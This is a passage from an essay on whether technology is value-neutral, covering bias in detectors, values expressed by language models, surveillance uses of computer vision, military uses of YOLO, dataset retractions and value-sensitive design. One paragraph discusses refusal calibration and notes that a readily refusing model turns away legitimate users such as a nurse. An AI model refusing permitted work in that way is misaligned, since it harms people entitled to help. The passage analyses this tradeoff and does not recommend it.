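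The developer's choices also affect which groups the mistakes fall on. Suppose a tenth of the passers-by belong to a minority whose faces were rare in the training photographs, and the program wrongly flags them five times as often as it flags others. About 36 of every 100 wrongful stops would then fall on the minority. Raising the threshold would reduce stops for everyone but could leave the minority's share much the same. The police could use a higher threshold for the minority alone, but then they would have to identify its members, and would probably miss more of the wanted people among them. Collecting more photographs of the minority before training would be a better solution, but that is up to the developer.

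A developer can easily overlook such a gap because of how benchmarks average results. Birhane and colleagues found that the papers they studied consistently weighted every example equally when averaging and never discussed the choice. In a test with 900 pedestrians on foot and 100 in wheelchairs, one detector might find 882 of those on foot and 60 of those in wheelchairs, a total of 942. A second might find 94% of each group, a total of 940. The first detector ranks higher, although it misses 40 wheelchair users and the second misses 6. Equal weighting is defensible for many purposes, but a carmaker that relied on this ranking would choose the detector that is more dangerous for wheelchair users.

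Finally, the developer decides when the model is good enough to release. Jeffrey's own argument implies that this involves a value judgement. He held, following the statistician Bruno de Finetti, that people's decisions are really about actions, and that a rational choice of action depends on what is at stake. Publishing a model's weights is an action with consequences. Even if the developer lets the police set the threshold, it still has to judge whether the scores are reliable enough to give them.

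### Rewarding behaviour

Deployers of language models have less to adjust. Post-training largely determines when a model refuses a request, and these decisions can go wrong in the same two ways as police stops. A model that refuses more readily is less likely to help a poisoner but more likely to turn away a nurse who asks about lethal doses. A company that offers its model only as a hosted service sets this balance for all its customers, though it may let some of them adjust it.

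Post-training is also when developers most openly aim at moral values. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models to be helpful, harmless and honest. If it succeeds, Claude embodies these values even by van de Poel and Kroes's intention test. We still need to ask whose idea of harmlessness the model learns. Johnson and colleagues mention PALMS, an early OpenAI dataset meant to align GPT-3's answers with human rights principles. Of the people who rated the answers, 77% were white and 74% were US citizens.

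### American summaries

Johnson and colleagues studied GPT-3 in 2021, before OpenAI had done much post-training, and published a revised account in 2026. Each member of the team, which had ties to ten countries, chose well-known texts with clear values that differed from those of most Americans. The team had GPT-3 summarise each English text six times, and texts in other languages more often, then discussed whether the summaries had kept the original values.

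The most striking result came from an Australian firearms law that makes gun ownership a privilege subject to public safety. One summary warned of "the end of the right to self-defense" and urged Australians to tell their representatives to vote against the bill. But four of the six summaries kept the law's values reasonably well. The results were worse for other texts:

| Text | Summaries | Result |
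|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | 6 | 4 kept the values; 1 reversed them |
| Simone de Beauvoir on men's ideal of women | 9 | 3 kept the values; 6 changed them |
| Angela Merkel on Germany's duties to refugees | 20 | 6 stayed close; 10 changed the values |
| French government text on secularism | 12 | 1 kept the original framing |
| UN convention on women's rights | 8 | 7 kept the values |

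Johnson and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 often recast texts in American terms because of its training data. In one summary, it turned de Beauvoir's criticism of male domination into the claim that women find nice men boring. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 changed the UN convention less because many countries had negotiated its wording.

The study shows that a model can change the values in a text when a user only asked for a shorter version, even without any post-training to encourage it. It is weaker evidence that the changes were specifically American. GPT-3 also distorted a speech by Malcolm X, an American, and it struggled with Lithuanian. Some of the distortion may have occurred because the model was bad at summarising irony and unfamiliar arguments. A fair comparison would have included texts with typical American values, to see whether those values survived better.

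The judgements of stability are also questionable. Johnson and colleagues count an excerpt from a UNESCO recommendation as another success. In the excerpt, UNESCO asks people to limit the environmental damage that AI causes, yet several of the summaries describe AI favourably as a tool for fighting climate change. Johnson and colleagues describe their examples as illustrative rather than statistically representative, and nobody can repeat the tests because OpenAI no longer offers that version of the model.

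### Values in Claude's conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude in one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended on more than facts. Claude models then listed the values Claude had shown in each conversation, either by stating them or through its advice. For instance, advising someone with an unsuitable job to try reshaping it might count as valuing "personal agency". Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

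The researchers found 3,307 different values. Most were rare, but helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Many depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in advice on relationships, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude mostly supported the values users expressed. It strongly resisted them in 3.0% of conversations, typically when a request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

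This is good evidence of what Claude tended to express in ordinary use, which a questionnaire can't provide. The number 3,307 is less informative because it depends on how finely one divides the labels. Many of the most common values, such as clarity and thoroughness, are also performance values that any good assistant would have. Huang and colleagues note that their list fits Anthropic's aim of a helpful, harmless and honest model. That is encouraging, but Claude supplied both the conversations and the labels, so the labels may miss the same things it does. The study also didn't compare Claude with a version that had no post-training, so it can't show how much of the pattern came from Anthropic's choices rather than from what users asked.

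### Three models fill in a questionnaire

Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether a Chinese model has different values from American ones. He gave DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 and ChatGPT (4o) a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. The questionnaire describes 40 people, such as a man who likes to be in charge and tell others what to do. Respondents rate how similar they are to each person on a scale from 1 to 6.

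All three models gave high ratings to people who care about others or about justice and nature. Segerer had predicted that DeepSeek would rate these people higher than the American models did, in line with a more collectivist culture, but there was no clear difference. He also predicted that DeepSeek would give lower ratings to people who seek power or success. It did, but the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% interval that ran from almost no difference to an enormous one.

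DeepSeek's explanations make the cultural interpretation doubtful. When asked about a man who wants to impress others, it answered that as an AI it has no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also said it had no personal desire to impress anyone, but it chose "a little like me" on the grounds that its developers judge its performance. The two models may differ mainly in how literally they interpret a question written for humans. Segerer acknowledges that the cause could be a design choice about how an AI should talk about itself. His study compares only three models, which differ in training data, post-training and much else, so it doesn't show that Chinese text caused the difference in their answers.

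### Values in words and values in use

All three studies examine what models write, which may have little to do with what people use them for. A language model could praise privacy in its essays and still write code for tracking people. Another might never mention privacy but refuse to identify anyone from a photograph. The second model does more to discourage surveillance, though the first would score better on a questionnaire about privacy. Segerer cites earlier research in which language models explained values well when asked directly, but seemed to miss implicit violations of them in realistic situations.

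The gap between a model's words and its use is smaller when people use it for advice. A patient who asks whether to have a risky operation may act on the answer. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) therefore measures models' values by their recommendations in invented medical cases, alongside a survey of physicians. It warns of a "deployment monoculture", in which one very consistent model becomes the default source of advice. A doctor who puts a long life ahead of comfort, or the reverse, influences their own patients, and other doctors may lean the other way. A single model with either preference could influence millions of patients in the same direction.

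Refusals also affect use, so Claude's strong resistance in 3.0% of conversations is the closest the three studies come to measuring how a value affects it. But the studies don't show whether the users gave up, rephrased the request or went to another model. They also don't settle whether a developer could change a model's values without changing its abilities.

A model's abilities also influence how people use it, and asking the model for its opinions would not reveal this. An agent that is much better at programming than at legal work favours people who need software over those who need legal help, however even-handed its answers are. To see which uses a capability favours, researchers have to look at what people build with it, as some did by tracing computer vision papers to surveillance patents.

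## How vision models and datasets were put to other uses

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) traced computer vision research to the patents that cite it. It covered papers from 1990 to 2020 from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the most influential conference in the field. The final version, published in Nature in 2025, links more than 19,000 papers to more than 23,000 patents. The team also read 100 papers and 100 patents line by line, and 90% of those papers and 86% of those patents involved extracting data about people, according to the publisher's press release, which appears in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. The number of papers contributing to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

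Kalluri and colleagues conclude that computer vision underlies a "paradigm of surveillance" and is not merely a neutral pursuit of knowledge. Their figures are good evidence that the field is preoccupied with people, but weaker evidence about surveillance, because the team uses that word for much more than monitoring crowds with cameras.

### What counts as surveillance

The readers classified each document by the most specific kind of human data it dealt with. The 2023 version gives the breakdown:

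| What the technology analyses | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, for example people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Places where people live, work or travel | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only things unrelated to people | 1% | 1% |

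The third row is the most doubtful. One paper in it proposed dividing a scene into objects and illustrated this with a picture of an office. Without that row, the totals fall to 72% of papers and 70% of patents, still a large majority.

Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance most broadly as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. A car that brakes for a pedestrian and a program that finds a tumour in a scan both meet this definition. They defend its breadth by arguing that the mere possibility of being watched makes people afraid and leads them to censor themselves. This argument is plausible for cameras in a station but much less so for the scan.

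The readers also looked for any technology that kept a person's data entirely under that person's control, such as a health monitor that stores everything at home. They found none in 200 documents, a more worrying result than the 90%. This suggests that few inventors treated such control as a selling point, but it doesn't prove that all the data goes to someone else, because papers rarely mention where data will go.

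The sample also contains only papers cited by at least one patent, so it can't show how much of the research that nobody patented concerns people.

### Searching patents for keywords

The team searched 23,000 patents for 57 words and phrases, because there were too many patents to read closely. The list included obvious choices, such as "surveillance" and "prisoner", but also everyday words such as "hand", "man", "office", "street" and "pedestrian". A patent containing any of these terms counted as a surveillance patent, and a paper counted as used in surveillance if at least one such patent cited it. A patent for emergency brakes would therefore count if it mentioned pedestrians. The press release for the final version also uses the more careful phrase "surveillance-enabling".

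The team checked each word by reading ten random patents that contained it, and dropped unreliable ones such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. With only ten patents per word, this check could miss problems. If a word is misleading in one patent out of ten, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the sample includes no misleading case.

Still, the search flagged only about 11,000 of the 23,000 patents, or 48%, while the readers found human data in 86% of their sample. By the team's definition, the search probably missed more patents than it wrongly included. Kalluri and colleagues call their counts lower bounds, which is reasonable under that definition, but someone who takes surveillance to mean watching people without their consent has no reason to agree.

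Counting by paper produces higher figures than counting by patent. In the 2010s, 79% of the papers with citing patents had a link to surveillance. Suppose that each patent independently has a 48% chance of containing a keyword, and that k patents cite each paper. Then

share of papers with a link = 1 − 0.52ᵏ

The share is 48% with one patent per paper, 73% with two, and 86% with three. A figure of 79% is therefore compatible with about half of all patents being unrelated to surveillance.

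The fivefold rise is partly due to inventors citing far more vision research. In the 2023 version, which compares eight years from each decade, the number of papers with citing patents rose 3.5-fold, from 664 in the 1990s to 2,327 in the 2010s. The share of those papers linked to surveillance rose 1.58-fold, from 50% to 79%. Together, these increases produce a rise of about 5.5 times. If the share had stayed at 50%, the number of papers linked to surveillance would still have risen 3.5-fold, so the increase in the share is better evidence that the field changed. Paper titles also changed, from words such as "edge" and "surfaces" to words such as "action" and "person".

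A citation does not prove that an invention depended on the paper. Over 99% of the links in the citation database were correct, but a patent can cite a paper just to explain how the new invention differs. Many patents also never lead to a product. The counts don't measure how much vision research helped surveillance, because strong demand for tracking people would produce much the same pattern even if the research helped every use equally.

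The team also asked whether a few institutions were responsible. At 74% of institutions and in 83% of countries, most papers cited by patents were linked to surveillance. The same was true of 69% of subfields, including prominent ones such as "computer graphics" and "background subtraction". Kalluri and colleagues take this as evidence that surveillance is normal throughout the field. A very broad set of keywords would also produce this result. Both explanations are probably partly right, because separating a moving figure from its background is useful for watching people and for many other things.

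### A much smaller estimate

*Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used a far narrower definition. It counted papers about six tasks: recognising faces, recognising the same person in different videos, recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system. The researchers used a language model to find these tasks in the papers' titles and abstracts.

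| | Kalluri and colleagues | Acharya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers considered | Papers from one conference that patents cite | About 260,000 English-language vision papers |
| Period | 2010s | 2015–2019 |
| What makes a paper count | A patent citing it contains one of 57 terms | The paper itself deals with one of six tasks |
| Share | 79% | 5.5% |
| Change over time | Up from 50% in the 1990s | Roughly steady |

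The two results are compatible. Acharya and colleagues left out vehicle tracking, "video surveillance" as a general topic, and techniques such as removing noise from images, which can improve both wedding photographs and security footage. They call their estimate conservative. About half of the vision papers from 2019 mentioned common general-purpose tasks such as object detection, and most of the disagreement is about these papers.

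Acharya and colleagues would not count the original YOLO paper, which Redmon presented at CVPR in 2016, because object detection isn't one of the six tasks. Kalluri and colleagues would count it if a single patent that cited it contained the word "street". The 5.5% figure is the better starting point for estimating what researchers set out to do, though it is too low because some work on general tasks also has surveillance in view. The higher figure better reflects how the research was later used.

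### When the use was the plan

Kalluri and colleagues dispute the claim, common among defenders of neutrality, that surveillance is something bad actors do with research meant for other purposes. They counted what papers and patents state openly about their own technology. One paper listed "people monitoring in public areas" among its applications, and one patent mentioned patrolling the border between the United States and Mexico. A company that uses the first paper to monitor people in public isn't repurposing the research, because the paper lists that use.

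This is the study's most important point for the neutrality thesis, and it doesn't depend on the keywords. A method that researchers openly design for following people is not a general tool that somebody later misused. But this argument covers fewer cases than the 90% suggests, because a researcher may show that a method can find people while intending it for cars or robots rather than police cameras.

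The word "object" can make researchers' intentions harder to see. One paper defined "objects" to include human body parts as well as the things people handle. Another claimed to improve object classification and never mentioned people in its text, but small print in its first figure listed the classes "person" and "person sitting". In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Myra Cheng, a member of the team that studied these papers, said "You're literally objectifying people" and that this makes it easier to ignore the consequences for them.

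Calling people "objects" obscures how often a supposedly general method is tested on people, and researchers could easily mention this. The word isn't necessarily meant to hide it. A detector does the same calculations for a person as for a zebra, and engineers need a name for whatever is inside the bounding box.

Military use is also less surprising than the word "repurposing" implies. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) describe a long partnership between AI research and the US Department of Defense, which has funded the field since the 1960s. They draw on a study by Widder and colleagues of the department's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023. Even in some calls for "basic" research, which supposedly has no particular use in view, the department favoured applicants who would build long-term relationships with it or train students for defence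 work.

This shows what the funder wanted, but not that every funded project served that aim. The Office of Naval Research helped pay for Redmon's work, but nothing in YOLOv3 is specific to ships or weapons. Still, a researcher with such a grant can't plausibly claim to be astonished when the military takes an interest in the results.

### YOLO without its creator

The YOLOv3 report closes with mostly sarcastic worries about personal data and the military. Redmon and Farhadi noted that many people in the field worked at Google and Facebook, and mockingly concluded that the technology was "in good hands". They were more serious in hoping that people would use computer vision for things like counting zebras, and they cited a real project that estimated animal populations from volunteers' photographs. They said researchers must at least consider the harm their work might do and think of ways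 to reduce it, but they proposed none for YOLOv3.

In February 2020, during an argument about conference papers, Redmon announced that he had left the field. NeurIPS had begun asking authors to describe how their work might affect society. Roger Grosse, a professor at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that someone should decide not to submit because of such effects. Redmon offered his own experience, writing that his concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore", as The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* reports.

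Grosse thought that predicting effects on society was a job for specialists. Redmon called this a really bad argument for researchers to ignore those effects. Others suggested that Redmon use his reputation to raise awareness, or work only on medical images. According to Synced, he said that face recognition would not get developed if enough researchers considered its risks. His own concern would not have been enough, because the field didn't need him in particular.

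By June 2020, developers other than Redmon had released a new version of YOLO. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 201*, thought the developers' identity and motives were bigger news than the software, and described a history of "multiple owners" and fights over the name. By 2024 the series had reached its tenth version. A technical review of the series, *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), calls Redmon's YOLOv3 still the most popular version, six years after its release and four years after he publicly regretted the direction of his research.

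There is strong evidence that open detectors in general have been put to military use, but the evidence for YOLO in particular is weaker. In Ukraine, small attack drones can now steer themselves over the last stretch to a target that a pilot has selected. Most of the algorithms for this come from free open-source models, according to a study by CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported by Breaking Defense (2025). CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says drones can lock on to a target from up to 2 kilometres away. EDR Magazine's *Combat use of AI in Ukraine* notes that since early 2024 more videos of attack drones have shown a box around the vehicle they are about to hit.

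Any object detector draws such boxes, so the videos don't show which software is in use. The clearest mention of YOLO is in *Computer Vision for UAV-Based Reconnaissance Under Conditions of Modern Warfare*, where Kot, a researcher in Kyiv, recommends YOLO-type detectors for finding military vehicles, fortifications, artillery and groups of soldiers from the air. This is a proposal rather than a deployed weapon, but YOLO is free, fast and popular, and small drones have little computing power, so some of them seem likely to run a version of it.

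People also disagree about whether this use is bad. Redmon objected to military applications in general, while someone who supports Ukraine's defence may think that guiding its drones is among the best uses of a detector. Russia has developed targeting software for its own drones too. A defender of neutrality could cite this as a strong example, since the same capability serves both armies. A critic could answer that the capability makes small drones deadlier on both sides, and that the people they attack have no reason to consider this even-handed.

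### Faces that stayed in circulation

Two cases suggest that datasets are no easier to recall than software, even though a university or company usually hosts them. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of photographs of well-known people, gathered from the web for face recognition research. DukeMTMC was video of people walking around Duke University's campus, for research on following a person from one camera to the next. Both makers withdrew their datasets in 2019 after critics raised concerns about privacy and consent.

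In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan studied about 1,000 papers to find out what happened next. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, both datasets remained online in various forms, and researchers published hundreds of papers that relied on such data. Some people had altered the pictures for new purposes. During the pandemic, for example, they added masks to the faces to train programs to recognise people wearing masks.

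The masked faces are a true case of repurposing, because nobody who collected celebrity photographs years before the pandemic was planning for it. In most of the other cases, researchers went on using face pictures for face recognition and campus video for tracking, which is not repurposing. But they ignored the makers' decision to stop. Someone who downloads an altered copy under a new name may not know about that decision.

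DukeMTMC is a harder case for the neutrality thesis than YOLO. A detector like YOLO can count zebras, but video labelled to show which person is which has few uses apart from tracking people. On Brey's account of central uses, the dataset therefore has a built-in tendency that YOLO lacks. The people in the video also had grounds for complaint before anyone trained a model on it, because the cameras had already recorded them. That complaint is about how Duke's researchers made the dataset, so arguing that a dataset is harmless until someone uses it doesn't answer it.

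The withdrawal also came while demand was growing. Papers on recognising the same person across videos increased from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019, according to Acharya and colleagues. Researchers needed a common test to compare their results, so a new paper that dropped DukeMTMC would have been harder to compare with the old ones.

One proposed remedy is for an independent organisation to look after a dataset for as long as the dataset exists. The *State of AI Ethics Report* considers this idea noble but unlikely to succeed, because such work is hard to fund and academics get credit mainly for record-breaking results.

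Another withdrawal, that of the Tiny Images dataset, had more encouraging effects. An audit led the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to take down the dataset, which had featured in hundreds of papers. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), a thesis that includes the audit, credits it with influencing other dataset creators. The curators of ImageNet, the collection of photographs behind the well-known contest, blurred the faces in it, and another team made PASS, a dataset with no people in it.

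The claims about the thesis's influence come from the thesis itself and may be biased, but these are real changes that protect the people in the pictures. They do much less to prevent surveillance. A developer can train a model on PASS to recognise shapes and textures, then train it a little more on pictures of people. The model would still have learned most of what it needed from the pictures without people.

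### Google and Project Maven

Google had a contract to help develop the vision technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video by computer. The company said in 2018 that it was supplying TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified footage, and that people would review the images the software flagged.

TensorFlow has no military purpose, and the Pentagon could have downloaded it without asking. In this respect it resembles van de Poel and Kroes's hygrometer. But under the contract, Google's engineers also helped the Pentagon adapt general tools to drone video, which is more like making the special museum hygrometer. The defence that Google merely supplied neutral software therefore applies much better to TensorFlow itself than to the engineers' work.

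Google's workers campaigned against the project, and the company did not renew the contract. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who urge researchers to refuse military collaborations, think the campaign slowed Google's move towards the military. That seems plausible, though they don't estimate how much it slowed. Google later joined Amazon in selling cloud services to Israel's government and armed forces, and workers at both companies began a new campaign. Google has also announced a generative AI project with Lockheed Martin, one of the largest weapons manufacturers.

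Maven continued without Google, and the data company Palantir now supplies a system of that name. *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the US military combined Maven with Anthropic's Claude for planning during the war with Iran. Claude is an even more general tool than TensorFlow's object recognition, and Anthropic had refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance in a dispute over the terms of a government contract.

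### From zebras to mangroves

Conservationists have also repurposed vision models. Researchers tracked feral horses in aerial video with YOLO11, a detector for everyday objects. Agricultural uses of the YOLO series fill a separate review, also called *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024). If YOLO's makers had been able to withdraw it in 2020, these projects would have needed another detector.

Redmon has returned to computer vision with a narrower aim. He now works at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and he and Farhadi both contributed to a model of satellite images. Herzog, Bastani and colleagues (2025) explain in *OlmoEarth* that they built the model for environmental and humanitarian organisations, which often can't afford to train such models. In April 2026 Redmon gave a talk at a workshop on AI and peace. In *The Real AI Alignment Problem*, Redmon (2026) describes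 the talk as a summary of his thinking since he left the field after YOLOv3.

OlmoEarth depends on repurposed data. Herzog and colleagues chose 285,288 places around the world and collected up to a year of satellite images for each. They hid parts of the images during training, and the model learned to predict what was missing. It also learned to predict maps, including OpenStreetMap, which volunteers had drawn to help people find their way around. The volunteers' work helps the model map mangroves, even if none of them had that use in mind.

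OlmoEarth is general within its field. After further training on each task, it did best on 19 of 29 tasks in a comparison with 12 other models. Ai2's *OlmoEarth* (2025) lists uses such as finding lost mangroves, identifying crops on small farms in Africa, and estimating how dry vegetation is before the fire season.

OlmoEarth is also almost useless for following a person, because each pixel covers 10 metres of ground and a whole crowd may fit into a few of them. The team tried adding aerial pictures with 2.5-metre pixels and dropped them because the results didn't improve significantly, not to protect privacy. By the intention test, OlmoEarth doesn't embody privacy, even though it threatens privacy much less than YOLO does. The case that it embodies care for the environment is stronger, since its makers aimed at that and partner organisations already use it in conservation.

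A model designed for a narrower field can still have harmful uses. Ai2 promotes its OlmoEarth model's ability to detect ships, which helps officials catch illegal fishing boats but could also help a navy find targets. The software company Voxel51 reports that OlmoEarth's licence forbids military use, which suggests that Ai2 did not expect the design alone to prevent it.

### Stopping after the release

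Redmon's decision to publish YOLOv3 in 2018 mattered more than his decision to leave the field in 2020. The detector matched its rival RetinaNet on the older accuracy measure and processed each image in 51 milliseconds, compared with RetinaNet's 198. Live tracking and small drones need this kind of speed. Withholding YOLOv3 might have delayed such uses, though probably not for long because the field had so many competitors. It would also have delayed the wildlife counts.

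His departure may still have slowed the series a little, since about two years passed between YOLOv3 and the versions that other people made. Nobody can say how much better those versions would have been with his help, or whether the teams behind other fast detectors filled the gap.

Retracting a dataset mostly stops people who respect its makers' wishes, and they are probably not the people the makers were most worried about. A university laboratory may stop using the dataset when its makers ask, while a company selling person-tracking software can quietly keep its copy. So the number of papers that use a retracted dataset might fall by half while the number of cameras running models trained on it stays the same.

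Google's refusal had a better chance of making a difference because the Pentagon lost the help of Google's engineers and had to find it elsewhere. A company can also withdraw services that it runs on its own computers. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia report that Microsoft reduced its ties with the Israeli military after reports that the company was storing surveillance data about Palestinians, and they give its workers' protests part of the credit. Unlike Redmon, who had no customers to turn away, Microsoft could do this because the military depended on its cloud.

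The indirect effects are harder to judge. Trinity College Dublin quotes Abeba Birhane, who helped lead the patent study, urging vision researchers to use their right to conscientious objection and to "collectively protest and cancel surveillance projects". Redmon's case made such refusal more familiar, and the audit of Tiny Images changed how some curators treat faces. But the patent figures can't show whether any of this reduced surveillance. Patents take years to follow a paper, so Kalluri and colleagues left papers from 2018 and 2019 out of their comparison of decades. The fivefold rise they found therefore ends with research from 2017, before the Maven protests, the retractions and Redmon's departure.

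## Value-sensitive design and its limits for general models

Redmon and Farhadi said that researchers should think about the harm their work might do, but they offered no procedure for doing so. Value-sensitive design is one such procedure, in which designers identify the people a technology affects, find out what those people value, and turn the values into design requirements. Batya Friedman, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, has developed the method with colleagues for about three decades.

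### Three kinds of investigation

Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, divide the work into three kinds of investigation:

- In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what exactly those values mean.
- In an empirical investigation, they study the people, for instance with surveys, interviews or experiments.
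- In a technical investigation, they examine how existing technology helps or hinders the values, and build something that supports them better.

Designers repeat these investigations because the results of one often change another. For example, Friedman's team ran a project on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The team first defined informed consent as requiring that users receive accurate information about benefits and harms, understand it, be competent to decide, choose freely and have a clear chance to refuse. The main browsers of 1999 fell well short of this because they still accepted every cookie by default. The team then added a sidebar to the Mozilla browser that listed each cookie as it arrived. Early trials showed that people who face constant requests for consent become numb to them, so the team added minimal distraction to the definition's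 requirements.

The method also distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are everyone else it affects. Designers often forget the indirect ones. According to Friedman and colleagues, medical record systems have often suited hospitals and insurers while neglecting patients' privacy.

### The camera above the plaza

*The Watcher and the Watched* (2006), by Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, is mainly about indirect stakeholders. The team put a camera on top of a university building and showed its live view of a plaza with a fountain on a 50-inch screen, which covered the window of an office below. They wanted to know whether a screen could give people in windowless offices some of the benefits of a view. Early results were mixed. People looked at the screen as often as at a real window, but long looks through the window did more to relieve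 mild stress.

The people crossing the plaza had not agreed to be part of anyone's view, so the team surveyed 750 of them. Only 22% said the display violated their privacy. But the survey also described seven places where the picture might appear, and 55% objected to at least one of them. The table gives the share who said that a setting was "not all right":

| Where the live picture appears | Men | Women |
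|---|---|---|
| An office in the building that has a window anyway | 19% | 28% |
| An office in the building without a window | 21% | 35% |
| An apartment half a mile away | 37% | 59% |
| An apartment in Tokyo | 35% | 57% |
| Millions of homes across the world | 33% | 54% |

Among people whose answers varied, 80% objected to the display being in a single apartment nearby, but only 66% objected to it being in thousands of homes in the city. The researchers suggest that a bigger audience could be more acceptable because more people could send help. One interviewee found a lone viewer down the road creepier than one in Tokyo, because people in Tokyo "can't come here".

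The team also interviewed 120 people. Of these, 30 were in the plaza, 30 sat in front of the screen, and the rest imagined it. None of the 15 men at the screen objected to showing the picture in the nearby apartment, but 21% of the men in the plaza did. About half of the women in each place objected. Many more people objected to recording the picture, including 53% of the men at the screen and 93% of the women in the plaza.

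The researchers admit that their questions may have prompted worries about privacy, so the figures could be too high. The figures also come from one American campus, before smartphones were common, and nine in ten interviewees were between 18 and 25. The contrast between watching and being watched is more useful than the exact percentages, because a team that had consulted only the men who used the screen would have found almost no problems with it.

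### From privacy to pixels

Knowing that people care about privacy does not tell an engineer what to build. Van de Poel therefore proposes a "values hierarchy". It runs from values at the top, through the norms they imply in a particular setting, to precise design requirements at the bottom. Delft Design for Values (2018), a research institute's website, mentions chicken farming as one of his examples. In that case, the value of animal welfare could lead to the norm that hens need enough room, and then to a minimum floor area per hen. Designers can also work upwards by asking what each requirement is for.

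Suppose a railway company wants to use an object detector to spot dangerous crowding on its platforms. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy, and each leads to different requirements:

| What privacy means | Norm for the station | Design requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: others do not have the information | Learn as little as possible about passengers | Store the number of people and delete all pictures |
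| Control: people decide what to share | No identification without consent | No face matching; low-resolution output |
| Contextual integrity: information goes only where people find it fitting | Platform video is for platform safety | No access for advertisers or passengers' employers |

The system can follow the norm against identifying people without their consent by reducing the resolution of the video it shows and stores. An adult's head is about an eighth of their height, so a passenger who is 240 pixels tall in the original video has a head about 30 pixels tall, which may be enough to recognise them. If the passenger is only 24 pixels tall in the reduced version, the head is 3 pixels tall and the face is unrecognisable. The detector can still count people because it can process the full picture before the system shrinks it.

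However, meeting the requirements might not satisfy the norm. A guard could still follow a bright yellow coat from camera to camera and then see its owner at the ticket gate. The designers would have to test for this and perhaps remove colour too.

Values can also conflict. If a station stores no clear pictures, staff may take longer to find a lost child. Van de Poel lists several ways to handle such conflicts. Designers can combine the values into a single score, set a minimum for each, reinterpret one of them, or look for a new design that avoids the conflict. The railway might encrypt clear video, keep it for ten minutes, and let staff unlock it only when a child is missing. The railway would then no longer face a simple choice between privacy and safety, though some passengers would still object.

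The hierarchy works in this example because the railway has already decided what the detector is for. The same requirements would hardly constrain YOLOv3 itself, which cannot match faces and outputs a list of boxes rather than pictures. A developer could meet both requirements without protecting passengers, because anyone can use those boxes to crop images of people from the original video and run face recognition on the images.

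### Whose values count?

Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that value-sensitive design has no ethical theory for choosing among values. Friedman and colleagues define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Van de Poel notes that some people consider it important to treat other races or genders differently, which doesn't make discrimination valuable. Designers need some reason to reject such values, and they can't get one from a survey. They also can't tell from a survey whether the plaza camera was wrong because 22% of people thought it violated their privacy. Someone who only weighs benefits against harms might accept the camera, while someone who believes in a right to privacy might consider it wrong even if only one person objected.

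Van de Poel replies that designers have to work amid moral disagreement, so the method should not commit to one theory. He wants designers to scrutinise what stakeholders say, if possible by deliberating with them. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) reports an empirical study in which different ethical theories encouraged different perspectives on the same technology, which is a good reason to consult several theories when looking for values. Consulting several doesn't help when they disagree about what to do, so Manders-Huits's objection still counts against treating the method's output as a verdict, though it counts less against using the method to find out whom a design might hurt.

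In 2012, Alan Borning, one of the method's developers, and Michael Muller made nearly the opposite complaint, that it relied too heavily on universal values. Friedman and colleagues hold that some values are universal but that cultures realise them differently. Inuit families in an igloo, for example, have conventions that protect privacy without separate rooms. Friedman and colleagues also list 13 values that computer systems often affect, from human welfare to calmness, and say that the list is incomplete.

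A list of values can lead designers to overlook one that matters locally. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) points out that consulting stakeholders can also fail, because they may not mention something important or the designers may never find the right people. The paper recommends using both a list and consultation, which seems sensible. However, a compromise among stakeholders can still favour the most powerful. Van de Poel accepts that such a compromise may be morally unacceptable even if all the powerful parties agree to it.

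### Values that arise in use

Another objection, which van de Poel attributes to Albrechtslund, is that use rather than design determines which values a technology realises. Friedman and colleagues had largely anticipated this. They say a screwdriver is good for turning screws and can also dig up weeds, but makes a poor pillow. Design makes some activities easier and others harder, and what people do also depends on their goals.

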